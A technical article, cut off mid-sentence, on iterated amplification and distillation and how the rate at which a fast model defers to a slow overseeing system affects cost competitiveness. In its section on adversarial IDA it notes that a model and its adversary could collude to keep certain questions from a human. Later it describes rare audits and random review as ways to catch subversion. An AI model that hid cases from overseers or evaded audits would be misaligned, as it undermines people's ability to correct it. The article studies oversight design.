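# Deferral rate and the cost competitiveness of iterated amplification and distillation

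## What is iterated amplification and distillation, and what does deferral add to it?

Iterated amplification and distillation is a method for training AI models on tasks that people can neither do nor judge without help. Paul Christiano developed it at OpenAI in the late 2010s for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their users want. The method alternates between two steps. In amplification, a person uses many calls to the current model to answer a question that a single call could not. In distillation, developers train a model to reproduce that answer in one call. The new model then replaces the old one, and both steps are repeated on harder questions.

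Training of this kind gives a developer two ways to answer a question. The slow system, in which a person (or a program in the person's place) makes many calls to a model, gives better answers but costs more each time it runs. The fast model answers in one call, but it imitates the slow system imperfectly, so some of its answers are wrong. The developer can use the fast model for every input, or use the slow system for inputs that the fast model is likely to get wrong.

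### The training loop

Iterated amplification requires people to be able to split a task into clear parts and do the smallest parts themselves. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains these requirements with the example of defending a large computer network. Nobody can check every detail of the network's security, but a person can break the job into smaller ones, such as thinking about attacks on the servers and attacks on the routers, and can judge whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

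1. Developers train a model on the easiest questions, using answers that people supply.
2. A person takes a slightly harder question, splits it into easy ones, gives those to the model and combines the answers.
3. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly, from the question alone.
4. The model now does in one call what used to take several. The person can therefore use it on questions one level harder, and the loop returns to step 2.

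Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, gives the scheme in one line of pseudocode, A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)), where H is the human and A the model. At first A gives random answers, so H can ignore them and work alone, and the model simply learns to imitate a person. In later rounds, the person's job changes from answering questions to coordinating copies of the model.

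Splitting every training question and combining the answers by hand would take far too much of the person's time. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, therefore trained a second model to imitate how the person does both. That model then produces most of the training data, and the person provides a much smaller number of demonstrations.

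Distillation is meant to reduce the number of model calls needed to complete a task. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, imagine teaching a neural network to multiply large whole numbers. The network can already add. It learns single-digit products and multiplication by ten from worked answers, and learns from demonstrations how to split a big product into smaller ones. To compute 384 × 19, it splits the problem into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19. It then splits 300 × 19 into 300 × 10 plus 300 × 9, and 84 × 19 into 80 × 19 plus 4 × 19. It continues until only single-digit products and multiplications by ten remain. Reaching the answer, 7,296, takes nine of these elementary products and five additions, for a total of fourteen calls to the network, not counting the calls that decide how to split. A network that had successfully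 distilled the task would need one call.

Fourteen calls is manageable, but the number can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and for large problems running the full tree even once is infeasible. Training avoids this by running only one level of splitting in each round and building on what earlier rounds have compressed. By the time training reaches 384 × 19, the network has already learned to compute 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 in a single call each, so the slow system splits the problem once, makes those two calls and adds the results. This depends on the compression working, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail, since a small standard network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call, even from correct answers.

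AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, follows the same pattern. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used a compute-intensive tree search to choose each move, and trained the program's policy network, which proposes moves without searching, to predict the search's choice. The final network scored 3,055 on the Elo scale of playing strength when it chose moves alone and 5,185 with the search switched on.

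The early evidence for iterated amplification itself comes from toy problems. Christiano and colleagues tried it on five algorithmic tasks. In one, the model sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item lands after many repetitions of the shuffle. To find its position after 20 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 10, then where an item starting there would be after 10 more. A hand-written program, rather than a person, split the questions into smaller ones. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of splitting per task, while direct training used tens of millions of labeled examples.

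The extra computation was modest too. Each slow answer took between 3 and 10 calls to the model, plus as many to the second model that imitated the splitting. Because the researchers trained on each answer about ten times, producing the answers only doubled the total computation per question. This is encouraging for a method that never sees a correct answer to a hard question. But a short program can split these tasks cleanly, and the experiments give no evidence on whether people can do the same for a messy real-world problem, or how many calls a good answer would then take.

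### Why build a model this way?

Cotra presents the scheme as a response to a trade-off between capability and safety. Developers can train a model on a broad goal, such as how satisfied its user is with the eventual results, and the model may then discover strategies that no person would have thought of. But nobody knows how to write down a goal that captures everything people care about, and a powerful model that optimizes an almost-right goal could do great damage. Developers can instead train a model to copy what a person would do, which is much safer but makes the model only about as capable as the person.

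Amplification is an attempt to exceed human-level performance without going back to the broad goal. Cotra's example is a model that has learned to work as a personal assistant about as well as a human assistant. The human can then assign one copy to the client's meeting schedule, another to lunch and another to the household budget, and combine their results into better decisions than an unaided person would make. Each copy still behaves as a human assistant would. The hope is that the whole arrangement stays aligned because a person builds it from steps that people already trust. Christiano made the more general argument in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that if developers can improve a model's decisions while preserving its alignment, they can do so repeatedly and end up with a model that is both powerful and aligned, without having to write down a goal.

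This is a hope, and Cotra lists the conditions it depends on. Combining many well-behaved copies must not produce a badly behaved whole. Distillation must not lose anything the overseer values or add new aims. At least some people must be able to keep improving their results by delegating, without reaching a limit.

Distillation is meant to reduce cost. Few people would buy a system that needed a person and many model copies to handle every email, even if it were trustworthy. Cotra reports that Christiano aims for the finished model to match conventionally trained ones in running cost. She thinks this is reasonable because the finished model is just another neural network with an unusual training history, though she leaves the cost of training as an open question. Her reasoning is sound for a fast model that works alone, but it does not cover one that keeps handing work back to the slow system.

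### Deferral and its costs

Evans and colleagues suggest handing work back to a slower process when distillation falls short. In their "IDA, Fast and Slow" arrangement, the fast model runs on every input, and the system then decides whether to also run the slow process, which can make up to a fixed number of calls to the same network. Developers could train that decision directly or base it on the fast model's confidence, provided the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, stop splitting tasks after training, so deferral in everyday use is an addition to the basic loop.

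The examples below all use the same imaginary service, which receives 1,000 questions a day. The fast model answers a question in one call, and an answer from the slow system costs as much as 20 of those calls.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Passing an input from the fast model to the slow system; many papers call it escalation | The fast model's answer to a tax question looks shaky, so the slow system answers it |
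| Deferral signal | The score that decides which inputs to defer | Any answer with confidence below 80% goes to the slow system |
| Deferral rate (*p*) | The share of inputs that go to the slow system | 100 questions out of 1,000, so *p* = 10% |
| Cost ratio (*k*) | The cost of one slow consultation divided by the cost of one fast call | *k* = 20 |
| Cascade | A cheap model answers first, and a costlier one runs only if that answer looks doubtful | The fast model answers all 1,000 questions and the slow system redoes 100 |
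| Router | A component that picks one model for each input before any model has answered | A small classifier sends 100 questions straight to the slow system and 900 to the fast model |
| Saving | The cost avoided compared with sending every input to the expensive model | The cascade costs 3,000 calls instead of 20,000, a saving of 85% |
| Overhead | The extra cost compared with a rival that does the same work without the alignment scheme | A rival does the work in 1,000 calls at the same price, so the overhead is 200% |
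| Cost-competitive | Costing about as much to build and run as rival systems, or less | If building costs are equal and only 5 questions a day need the slow system, the bill is 1,100 calls, 10% above the rival's |

Cascades and routers come from commercial engineering, where they are used to avoid paying for a large language model when a small one will do. In *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) distinguish them mainly by when the decision is made. A router chooses a model from the question alone, whereas a cascade gets an answer from one model before deciding whether to call another. Many production systems combine the two. The fast-and-slow arrangement is a cascade because the fast model always answers first.

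The timing of the deferral decision affects the cost. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that the cost of answering a question in a cascade includes every model that ran, so the service above incurs the cost of both systems for each of its 100 deferred questions. A router would run only the slow system on those questions, for a total of 2,900 calls instead of 3,000 (ignoring the cost of the router itself). That difference is small when the slow system is 20 times as expensive, and the extra 100 calls let the cascade see the fast model's actual attempt before deciding whether to defer. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) points out that a router that makes a single choice cannot revise it after seeing the answer.

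Research on cascades supplies measurements that the alignment literature lacks, and the setting can look very similar. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) studies a weak model that runs on a local device and passes some of its questions to a much more capable one. But the expensive model in such studies is usually a separate, larger model, whereas the slow system in iterated amplification is many calls to the fast model or an earlier version of it, often with a person in charge. That system could cost far more. Deferring does not guarantee a right answer either, since the expensive model in a cascade is what *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) calls "another fallible predictor". The same paper distinguishes making each call cheaper from making fewer expensive calls. Cascades do the second, and developers can combine them with techniques that do the first.

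A bigger difference is what people measure. Engineers who build cascades report savings, because their alternative is to send everything to the large model. Someone who wants an aligned system to be competitive has to consider overhead, because the alternative is a rival that never runs the slow system. In the example, the same 3,000 calls represent a saving of 85% and an overhead of 200%, so a large saving doesn't prove that the scheme can compete.

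In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes three ways an aligned system can lose to its rivals: it can cost more, perform worse or arrive later. He thinks cost would matter a great deal if AI takes over the economy gradually, since the designs that spread would be those that best combined price and performance. He also rates iterated amplification as weak on cost, though he offers this as a quick impression and gives no figures. A fast model that never deferred would cost as much to run as any other network of its size, while one that deferred everything would cost more than the slow system alone. Real systems will fall somewhere between, so whether the scheme is affordable could depend on how often the fast model defers.

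## Is the fast model meant to consult the slow system after training?

Descriptions of iterated amplification differ on whether the fast model should consult the slow system after training, and several leave the question open. Some of the confusion arises because the model can consult the slow system at two stages. During training, the slow system supplies answers for the model to learn from, and the developer pays for each answer once, however many people later use the model. After training, the slow system handles live questions, and the cost grows with usage. The deferral rate *p* covers only live questions.

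In the original scheme, the deferral rate after training is zero. A related proposal also limits consultation to training but involves a person less often. In other proposals, the fast model, while in use, refers questions it is uncertain about to the slow system or sends a few randomly chosen decisions to a person.

### Consultation in training only

Christiano and colleagues stop splitting questions once training ends. They expect that the model's learned procedure will generally not mirror the steps that produced its training answers, and they count this as an advantage. Solving an interesting problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole, and a model trained only on questions and final answers can learn a shorter procedure.

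Cotra's expectation of ordinary running costs applies to this design, but *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* requires that any part of the finished AI that developers did not train, such as a search procedure, also preserve alignment and run efficiently. A developer who wrapped the model in an expensive search could lose the cost advantage even if the model never deferred a question.

Cotra leaves open how much training would cost. The cost includes both the slow system's answers and the person's demonstrations. The person has to keep supplying demonstrations throughout training because the second model, which stands in for the person, has to predict how they respond to the main model's answers, and those answers keep changing as the main model improves.

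Developers may want the slow system to check the model as well as teach it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a scheme in which a person working with an earlier version of the model inspects the current one for deceptive or catastrophic behavior. This happens whenever the developers update the version that the model is learning from. The cost of these inspections therefore depends on how often they make such updates and doesn't grow with the number of questions customers ask.

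*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) still treats iterated amplification as a training method, grouping it with other ways of producing training signals. It treats a person deciding whether to accept a finished model's answer as a separate problem. In the experiments the paper reviews, judges were less accurate when they questioned a single model, which had to defend the wrong answer half the time, than when two models argued for opposing answers. A lone person checking the fast model's output is therefore a weak replacement for the slow system.

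### Replacing the person when the model is confident

A developer can cut the human share of the training cost without changing how the finished model works. Hubinger says in a footnote that the model can take the person's place in the slow system for a fixed fraction of questions, or more often when it is more confident. He considers the resulting procedure effectively the same.

His earlier post, *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, works out one version in detail. It adds a second model, the adversary, which learns to predict how good the first model's answers are.

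1. A person splits a question into two smaller ones.
2. The model answers both.
3. The adversary scores the two answers.
4. The procedure keeps the answer with the better score and works through the other question again from step 1.
5. The person combines the two results into an answer, or asks two more questions.

Following only the weaker answer at each level can save a great deal of work. If a question takes ten levels of splitting, with two smaller questions each time, this approach requires ten splits instead of the 1,023 needed to work through the whole tree. In later rounds, the model also fills in for the person wherever the adversary's score meets a confidence threshold.

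A commenter on the post proposed a more flexible rule, in which the procedure would flip a biased coin for each smaller question, with the adversary's score setting the odds. It might then work through neither question, one of them or both. Hubinger agreed that merging the steps this way was probably a good idea, but he expected the threshold to need adjusting during training because the adversary's early predictions would be very poor.

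The rule works much like deferral in a cascade, with the adversary's score as the deferral signal, but here the signal controls the share of *training* questions that go to a person. The finished model can still work alone, with *p* at zero.

The saving depends on how accurately the adversary judges answers. If it overrates a bad answer, the person never sees the mistake and the model trains on it. More worryingly, Hubinger raises the possibility that the two models could cooperate to keep a particular question from ever reaching a person, if they had developed goals of their own. A low consultation rate would then look like a sign of competence, even though the models were hiding the questions that most needed attention. He wrote the post as an exercise in specifying the method precisely, and warned that unsolved problems would probably stop it from producing an aligned AI.

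### Falling back on the slow system in use

The "IDA, Fast and Slow" proposal includes true deferral. The fast model always answers first, and a slow process with a capped number of calls may follow. Evans and colleagues expect the fast model to make larger errors on inputs unlike the training data. The slow process does not need a person, because the network has already learned from human demonstrations how to split questions and combine the answers.

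The system must weigh the slow process's greater accuracy against a penalty for time or computation, which the developers set in advance. Suppose the slow process carries the same penalty as 20 fast calls and, unrealistically, is always right. If a wrong answer is as bad as the penalty for 100 fast calls, the slow process is worth running only when the fast model has more than a 20% chance of being wrong, so the system should defer any answer with confidence below 80%. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 98%.

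So the proposal doesn't imply a particular deferral rate. The same fast model might rarely defer when recommending films but defer most of the time when checking drug doses.

Each way of deciding whether to consult the slow system has a drawback. If developers train this decision directly, they have to run both processes on every training question, even the easy ones. If they use the fast model's confidence instead, that confidence has to be calibrated, and neural networks are often poorly calibrated at first. Evans and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues, who found that image-recognition networks were poorly calibrated by default but that rescaling their outputs largely corrected this.

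The operator can also set the budget first. If a system receives all its questions in one batch with a fixed amount of time, it should spend more of that time on the harder ones. The operator then knows the total cost in advance, and the budget determines the deferral rate. An unusually hard batch may lower accuracy rather than raise the cost, because some questions that should go to the slow process won't.

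Evans and colleagues published this proposal in July 2019 to encourage research. They said they were not working on it themselves, and they gave no measured deferral rates or savings. They were also unsure how much a clever deferral rule would help on the mathematics and programming tasks they had in mind. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, spent a fixed proportion of its remaining match time on each move, regardless of the position's difficulty. Evans and colleagues also cite experiments by Fojo and colleagues in which networks that always did the same amount of computation performed about as well as networks that varied it. Any test of fallback would therefore need a fixed-effort system for comparison.

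Falling back on the slow system can serve safety as well as accuracy. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary of Christiano's views that he endorsed as a reasonable representation, describes training each new fast model to check with its overseer whenever it is uncertain what the overseer would approve of. The overseer is a slow system made up of a person and a team of AI assistants. The checks are meant to keep a small misunderstanding from growing as one model helps to supervise the next.

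In the comments on the FAQ, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, asked whether this checking was supposed to continue after training, with the finished model querying its overseer at run time. Dai also asked whether such queries were a "primary or backup safety mechanism" and whether the model would still be safe if the overseer were unavailable. Dai had already asked Christiano directly and had not received an answer.

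Christiano replied that the model may have to act without asking if the overseer is unavailable. The goal is a model that tries to do the right thing given that uncertainty. Showing that things will turn out well also requires an argument about how competent the model is and how difficult the situation is. Access to the overseer can make the problem easier.

On this view, run-time queries make a good outcome more likely, but the model's good intentions should not depend on them. An operator could lower the deferral rate to save money and, if Christiano is right, would lose some reliability without turning the model against its users. But a well-meaning model can still make a disastrous mistake, and Christiano did not indicate how often it would need to ask to avoid one. Some tasks may be safe only with an overseer on call, and for those *p* would have a minimum that the operator could not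 go below to match a cheaper rival.

### Consulting a person at random

Christiano has also described a form of oversight that uses very little human time. His article *Human in counterfactual loop*, on the website Arbital, considers automated systems that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or fight wars. Human approval for every decision would be slow and expensive. With no human involvement, a simple rule could go wrong in ways nobody foresaw. For example, a trading system that buys anything likely to rise in price might buy an asset that turns out to be frozen or legally problematic.

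Christiano proposes instead that each time the system needs a person's judgment, it send the case to a person with a small probability of, say, 0.001%. The person's answer may arrive long after the decision. Whether or not it sends the case, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction.

The person's answer therefore comes too late to correct most of the decisions that prompt it, but it gives the system a real answer to predict and helps it improve later predictions. The method is cheap because the system relies on these predictions and rarely consults the person. If a service receives 1,000 questions a day and each has a 0.001% chance of prompting a consultation, it will average one consultation every 100 days. Even if each consultation cost as much as 10,000 fast calls, consultations would add only 10% to the bill of a model that answers in one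 call. The service would also have to pay for a prediction on every question.

The delay also lets one person oversee many machines and spend hours on a case that a machine decided in seconds. Christiano suggests that a group, or even a whole democracy, could take the person's place.

He gives two reasons for not reducing the probability to zero. First, people who are almost never consulted may forget what they are supposed to do, although this is a weak constraint when one person reviews a few decisions a day from a warehouse of thousands of machines. Second, the system needs examples to learn from, and how many it needs depends on how well it already understands people. A sophisticated system that has heard someone ask for boxes to be handled carefully can predict that the person would object to dropping them, without any examples of dropped boxes. A weaker system may have to consult people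 regularly, though many similar systems can share the answers.

This saving means that nobody corrects a wrong prediction in time. Christiano accepts that a system with a weak understanding of people may make errors that a human overseer would have caught. His proposal for a $50,000 grant to study the idea, summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), identifies harm from such predictions as the main safety challenge. It also identifies the challenge of getting meaningful human oversight in areas too complex for people to reason about unaided. Amplification could help them, but each consultation would then involve a whole slow system and could cost far more than one person's time.

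Random consultation also ignores doubt when choosing cases, whereas fallback looks for doubtful answers. Christiano explains the benefit of ignoring doubt in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Any live case can become a training example, and the choice comes only after the system has made its decision. If the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, there can be no noticeable difference between those cases and the rest, so a system that behaves well on the training cases should also behave well on the others.

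This is a strong guarantee about typical behavior, but it gives little protection against rare disasters. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is a serious mistake, and a person reviews one decision in 100,000 at random. A review will catch a serious mistake about once in every billion decisions, and in that time the system will have made around 100,000 serious mistakes. A system that understands people well might avoid most of these mistakes anyway, but the random reviews would have done very little to prevent them.

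Other problems remain even when the sampling works. Dai (2019) notes in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that a system that keeps learning may still perform badly while it adjusts to new conditions. Its approximation of a person could also have values that no person has. And training might produce a model that pursues something other than accurate prediction.

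*Paul's research agenda FAQ* includes a harsher version of random consultation, in which the slow system audits the fast model's reasoning. Audits are rare because each one is extremely expensive, but failing one brings a very heavy penalty in training, so subversion should not be worthwhile even when an audit is unlikely. In principle, developers could halve the audit rate and double the penalty without changing the expected punishment. This works only if audits reliably detect subversion. The FAQ compares the model to companies, which falsify their accounts less when audits are thorough and frequent, but it gives no figure for how frequent audits must be.

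### Where the costs fall

| Design | Share of live questions that reach the slow system or a person | Main cost problem |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation in training only | None | Paying for enough good answers before release |
| Replacing the person when the model is confident | None | Saving human time in training without missing the questions that need it |
| Fallback in use | Depends on the stakes and on how often the fast model is unsure | Paying for the slow system on every deferred question |
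| Random consultation | 0.001% in Christiano's example | Paying for rare but expensive reviews, and for a prediction every time |

The more questions a service answers, the less training compute it uses per question. If a developer uses the equivalent of 10 million fast calls on slow answers during training, that adds ten calls per question for a service that answers a million questions over its lifetime, and a hundredth of a call per question for one that answers a billion. Fallback compute per question doesn't fall with scale, because twice as many questions of the same difficulty lead to twice as many consultations.

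Random consultation is harder to classify. The reviews are training examples, but they continue for as long as the system is in use, so the developer keeps paying for them. However, the system may not need more examples just because it has more customers, in which case the operator of a growing service could lower the probability of a review and keep the total number about the same.

A developer could also combine these designs, for instance by deferring doubtful questions and auditing a random sample of the fast model's confident answers. The audits might add little to the cost, but deferral could make the system several times as expensive to run as an ordinary model, because it can send a large share of live questions to the slow system.

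## How does average cost grow with the deferral rate?

The average cost of an input rises in a straight line with the deferral rate, and the cost ratio *k* sets how steep the line is. The formulas are simple bookkeeping, with the price of one fast call as the unit. In a cascade, the fast model answers every input at a cost of 1, and a share *p* of inputs then goes on to the slow system at a cost of *k*:

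Average cost of a cascade = 1 + *pk*

A router sends each input to only one of the two systems, so the fast model's cost falls on the remaining share, 1 − *p*. The router itself also costs something to run, *r* per input:

Average cost with a router = (1 − *p*) + *pk* + *r*

Raising the deferral rate by one percentage point adds the cost of *k*/100 fast calls to the average cost of a cascade, which is 0.2 fast calls when *k* is 20 and 10 when *k* is 1,000.

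Research on commercial cascades uses the same cost calculation. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) gives the example of an expensive model that costs 2.7 times as much as the cheap one. If the cascade accepts 80% of the cheap model's answers, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 2.7, or 1.54 times the cost of the cheap model. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) ran three cascades on difficult mathematics questions and found that cost rose linearly with the deferral rate.

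The cascade formula leaves out the cost of deciding what to defer. That cost is close to zero if the deferral signal is a by-product of the fast call, but some systems pay for a separate check on every answer. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) reports a test of such a system on 1,319 school mathematics problems. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna answered first, a second call to Luna rated its confidence in the answer, and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol took over when confidence was low. The cascade was about as accurate as Sol alone, which cost 2.19 times as much. Excluding the cost of the confidence checks, the ratio would have been 2.70, so the checks made up about 19% of the cascade's cost.

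### How often can the fast model defer?

Suppose a rival answers every input with one fast call of the same price. The rival's average cost is 1, so the cascade's overhead is *pk*. To keep that overhead below some fraction *t*, the deferral rate has to stay below *t*/*k*. With a limit of 10%, that gives:

| Cost ratio (*k*) | Highest deferral rate | Inputs per deferral | Saving at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
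| 10 | 1% | 100 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 99.89% |

These limits are demanding. In the fast-and-slow arrangement that Evans and colleagues proposed, the cap on the slow process's calls is roughly an upper bound on *k*. With a cap of ten calls, a developer could defer one question in a hundred. A cap of a hundred calls might make the slow answers much better, but the developer could then defer only one question in a thousand.

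Using a router relaxes the limit slightly, to (*t* − *r*)/(*k* − 1), but only if the router is very cheap. In an example with made-up prices from Elbakoury and Shah's team, the cheapest model costs $0.0006 per question, the most expensive costs $0.015, and a small classifier that does the routing costs $0.000066. The classifier costs less than half a percent as much as the most expensive model, but 11% as much as a fast call, so it would use up the whole 10% allowance before sending any questions to the slow system.

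### Turning a saving into an overhead

Savings and overheads describe the same bill from opposite ends. A system that saves some share of the cost of always consulting the slow system must cost (1 − saving) × *k*. Subtracting the rival's cost of 1 gives the conversion:

Overhead = (1 − saving) × *k* − 1

With *k* = 20, the imaginary service's 85% saving corresponds to its 200% overhead. The same saving would mean an overhead of only 5% if *k* were 7, and 1,400% if *k* were 100. Readers therefore need to know the cost ratio to interpret a reported saving.

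A cascade is cheaper than always consulting the slow system whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/*k*, so with *k* = 20 it could defer almost 95% of its inputs and still save money. Staying close to the fast model's cost requires a much lower deferral rate than even a large saving does. According to a bound that Elbakoury and colleagues derive, a router choosing between two models with a cost ratio of 25 can send up to 6.25% of questions to the expensive one and still cut the cost tenfold. To stay within 10% of the cheap model's cost, it could send only 0.42%, even if the router itself were free.

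In their example, a service answers two million questions a month. Using the strongest model for every question costs $30,000, while using only the cheapest costs $1,200. A three-model cascade costs $3,066, including checks. That is about 90% less than using the strongest model, but an overhead of 156% over using the cheapest.

### When the deferred inputs are longer

The formulas so far assume that deferred inputs are no longer than the others. Hard questions often come with more text to read or need longer answers, and in that case the share of *inputs* deferred understates the share of *work* deferred.

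Suppose that the 100 questions the imaginary service defers each day are three times as long as the other 900, and cost three times as much on either system. The fast model's daily bill is then 1,200 units, and the deferred questions make up 300 of them, or 25%. The slow system adds 6,000 units, so the overhead is 500%, rather than the 200% calculated from the deferral rate of 10%. The simple formula for overhead still works if *p* stands for the deferred inputs' share of the fast model's bill.

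Elbakoury and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a router sends 2% of requests to a model 25 times as expensive, and those requests are 100 times as long as the rest. By request count alone, the router appears to cut costs by a factor of 16.9 compared with using only the expensive model, but the true factor is 1.46. Compared with a rival that uses only the cheap model, its overhead appears to be 48% but is actually more than 1,600%.

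Such an extreme mix may be rare, but an operator can easily check for it. Reports of the deferral rate should also include the average length of the deferred inputs or, better, their share of total spending.

### Choosing the right rival

Many commercial systems also spend more on hard inputs, so a rival that answers everything in one cheap call is a simplified baseline. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, Claude models assess each request and vary how much they reason before answering. Customers pay for that reasoning as part of the output.

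OpenAI took another approach with GPT-5 in August 2025, using a router to send some questions to a slower reasoning model. Willison (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the share of users who used reasoning models on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These figures count people rather than questions, so they are not deferral rates, but they show that a commercial system may use its expensive model quite often.

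Competing systems can also have large extra costs. Zellinger and Thomson found that, on the hardest questions in a standard mathematics test, reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as models without extended reasoning.

A fair comparison therefore has to include the rival's own spending on hard inputs. If the rival sends a share *q* of inputs to a slow mode with the same cost ratio, its average cost is 1 + *qk*, and the overhead becomes:

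Overhead = (1 + *pk*) / (1 + *qk*) − 1

Suppose *k* is 20, the rival defers 10% of its inputs, and the aligned system defers 12%. Their average costs are 3 and 3.4, so the aligned system's overhead is 13%. The same system would have an overhead of 240% against a rival that never deferred.

The aligned system can also defer far more often under this baseline. In this example, it can defer up to 11.5% of inputs while keeping the overhead below 10%, compared with 0.5% if the rival never defers. In general, the largest share of inputs it can defer is *q*(1 + *t*) + *t*/*k*. When *k* is very large, the last term is close to zero, and the aligned system can defer about 11 inputs for every 10 that its rival defers.

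Competitiveness then depends on how often the aligned system consults its overseer about requests that the rival would simply answer. It might do so, for instance, because it is unsure whether the overseer would approve. In the example, 20 of its 120 daily consultations are of this kind. Both systems may need more computation for a difficult proof, and that extra computation largely cancels out when the two are compared.

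This favors iterated amplification, but only if the two slow systems cost about the same. If the rival's slow mode costs 20 fast calls and the amplified system's costs 100, then deferring 10% of inputs costs the rival an average of 3 fast calls per input and the amplified system an average of 11. That is an overhead of 267%, even though both defer equally often. Evans and colleagues recommend testing amplification against other methods that vary their computation, which would help show whether the more expensive consultation produces better answers.

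A rival can also decide to defer less. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers on its cheaper Go plan to reasoning models. They would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience, while The Decoder pointed to the cost of sending more questions to expensive models. Users could still choose a reasoning model manually.

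The Decoder also noted that the change removed a safety feature, because the router had been sending messages with signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. An aligned system that kept making these referrals would have been competing with a product that no longer had that expense. If a rival's automatic deferral rate falls to zero in some part of the market, the limit there returns to *t*/*k*.

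### Spreading the cost of training

Training adds a one-time cost to the formula. If it costs *F* and people use the model *N* times before the developer replaces it, the full average cost of a cascade is:

1 + *pk* + *F*/*N*

Suppose a developer collects a million slow answers as training examples, and each takes 1,000 fast calls to produce. The total is a billion fast calls. Spread over ten billion uses, that adds 0.1 fast calls per use, an overhead of 10%.

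Deferring 0.01% of live inputs to the same slow system would also add 0.1 per use, because 0.01% of ten billion is a million, the number of slow answers used in training. If the model answered twenty billion questions instead, the training cost per use would halve, but the deferral cost per use would stay the same.

A small service could struggle to pay for that many training examples. The imaginary service answers 365,000 questions a year, so if it had to pay for those million examples by itself within a year, they would add about 2,700 fast calls to the cost of each question. Frequent retraining also raises the cost per question, because each new set of examples is spread over fewer questions.

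Ordinary distillation can pay for itself quickly. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) spent $29.50 collecting 500 demonstrations from an expensive model, then showed relevant ones to a cheaper model as it worked, without further training. This saved $0.035 per task compared with using the expensive model, so the savings covered the cost of the demonstrations after 843 tasks.

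The break-even point can change greatly depending on which costs the developer counts. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), training a model to extract information from radiology reports cost about $6. With that cost spread over three years, training would become cheaper than buying the answers from a commercial model at around 900 reports a year. Including all 20 experimental training runs raised the cost to $72 and the break-even point to about 10,500 reports a year. Developers of an amplified system would have to count their failed attempts too.

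The savings from a smaller model also depend on how the operator runs the models. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) compares the environmental footprint of large translation models and their smaller, distilled versions. Processing many sentences together made the large model more efficient and removed some of the small one's advantage. The small model then had to translate hundreds of millions or even billions of tokens (short pieces of text) before its savings offset the footprint of its training.

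All three of these studies compare costs against the expensive model. Against a rival with an equally cheap fast model, there may be no break-even point. More use lowers the extra training cost per question, but the aligned system doesn't become cheaper than its rival unless it also saves money elsewhere. As with deferral, the extra cost is only the amount above the rival's own cost.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) separates the computation used to train the small model, to run the large one to produce its answers, and to train the large one. If developers need the large model only to teach one small model, they can get a better small model with the same computation by training it directly on data. Distillation can be more efficient when the large model already exists or has other uses.

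Iterated amplification partly meets that condition. Developers build each slow system from a model they trained in an earlier round, and deferral gives the slow system a second use. But the comparison with direct training assumes that suitable data exist, and iterated amplification is intended for questions where people can't supply the answers.

Operators can sometimes spread the cost of a live consultation by storing the answer and reusing it if the same question recurs. This is risky when questions only look the same. In a test described by Elbakoury and colleagues, a cache reused 22 answers for nearly identical questions, and all were wrong because the facts behind the questions had changed. A rival can store answers too, so caching won't necessarily reduce the overhead.

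### Delay

Deferral adds delay as well as cost. In a cascade, each deferred input waits for both systems. If the fast model takes 2 seconds, the slow system takes 60, and the deferral rate is 10%, then 90% of users wait 2 seconds and the other 10% wait 62, for an average of 8 seconds. A router would save the second group the first 2 seconds, minus the time it takes to choose a system. An operator could also start both systems at once, but would then pay for at least part of a slow consultation on every input.

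Zellinger and Thomson express delay in dollars so that they can add it to the total cost. They suggest that a minute's wait might cost a hospital about $1 when a model is writing medical notes, while an online shop may lose customers over a delay of a tenth of a second. They then compare cascades with sending every question straight to the large model. When waiting costs nothing, the large model alone is generally the better choice once a mistake costs more than $0.10. When waiting costs $10 per minute, that threshold rises to $1,000.

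When delays matter a lot, a cascade therefore looks better against a system that always consults but worse against a rival that rarely does, because the cascade's users wait more often than the rival's users. A company could report a large time saving over always consulting and still have a noticeably slower product than its competitors.

The problem grows when a model works through a long task on its own. If it defers each step with probability *p*, and the deferrals are independent, the chance that a task of *n* steps waits for the slow system at least once is:

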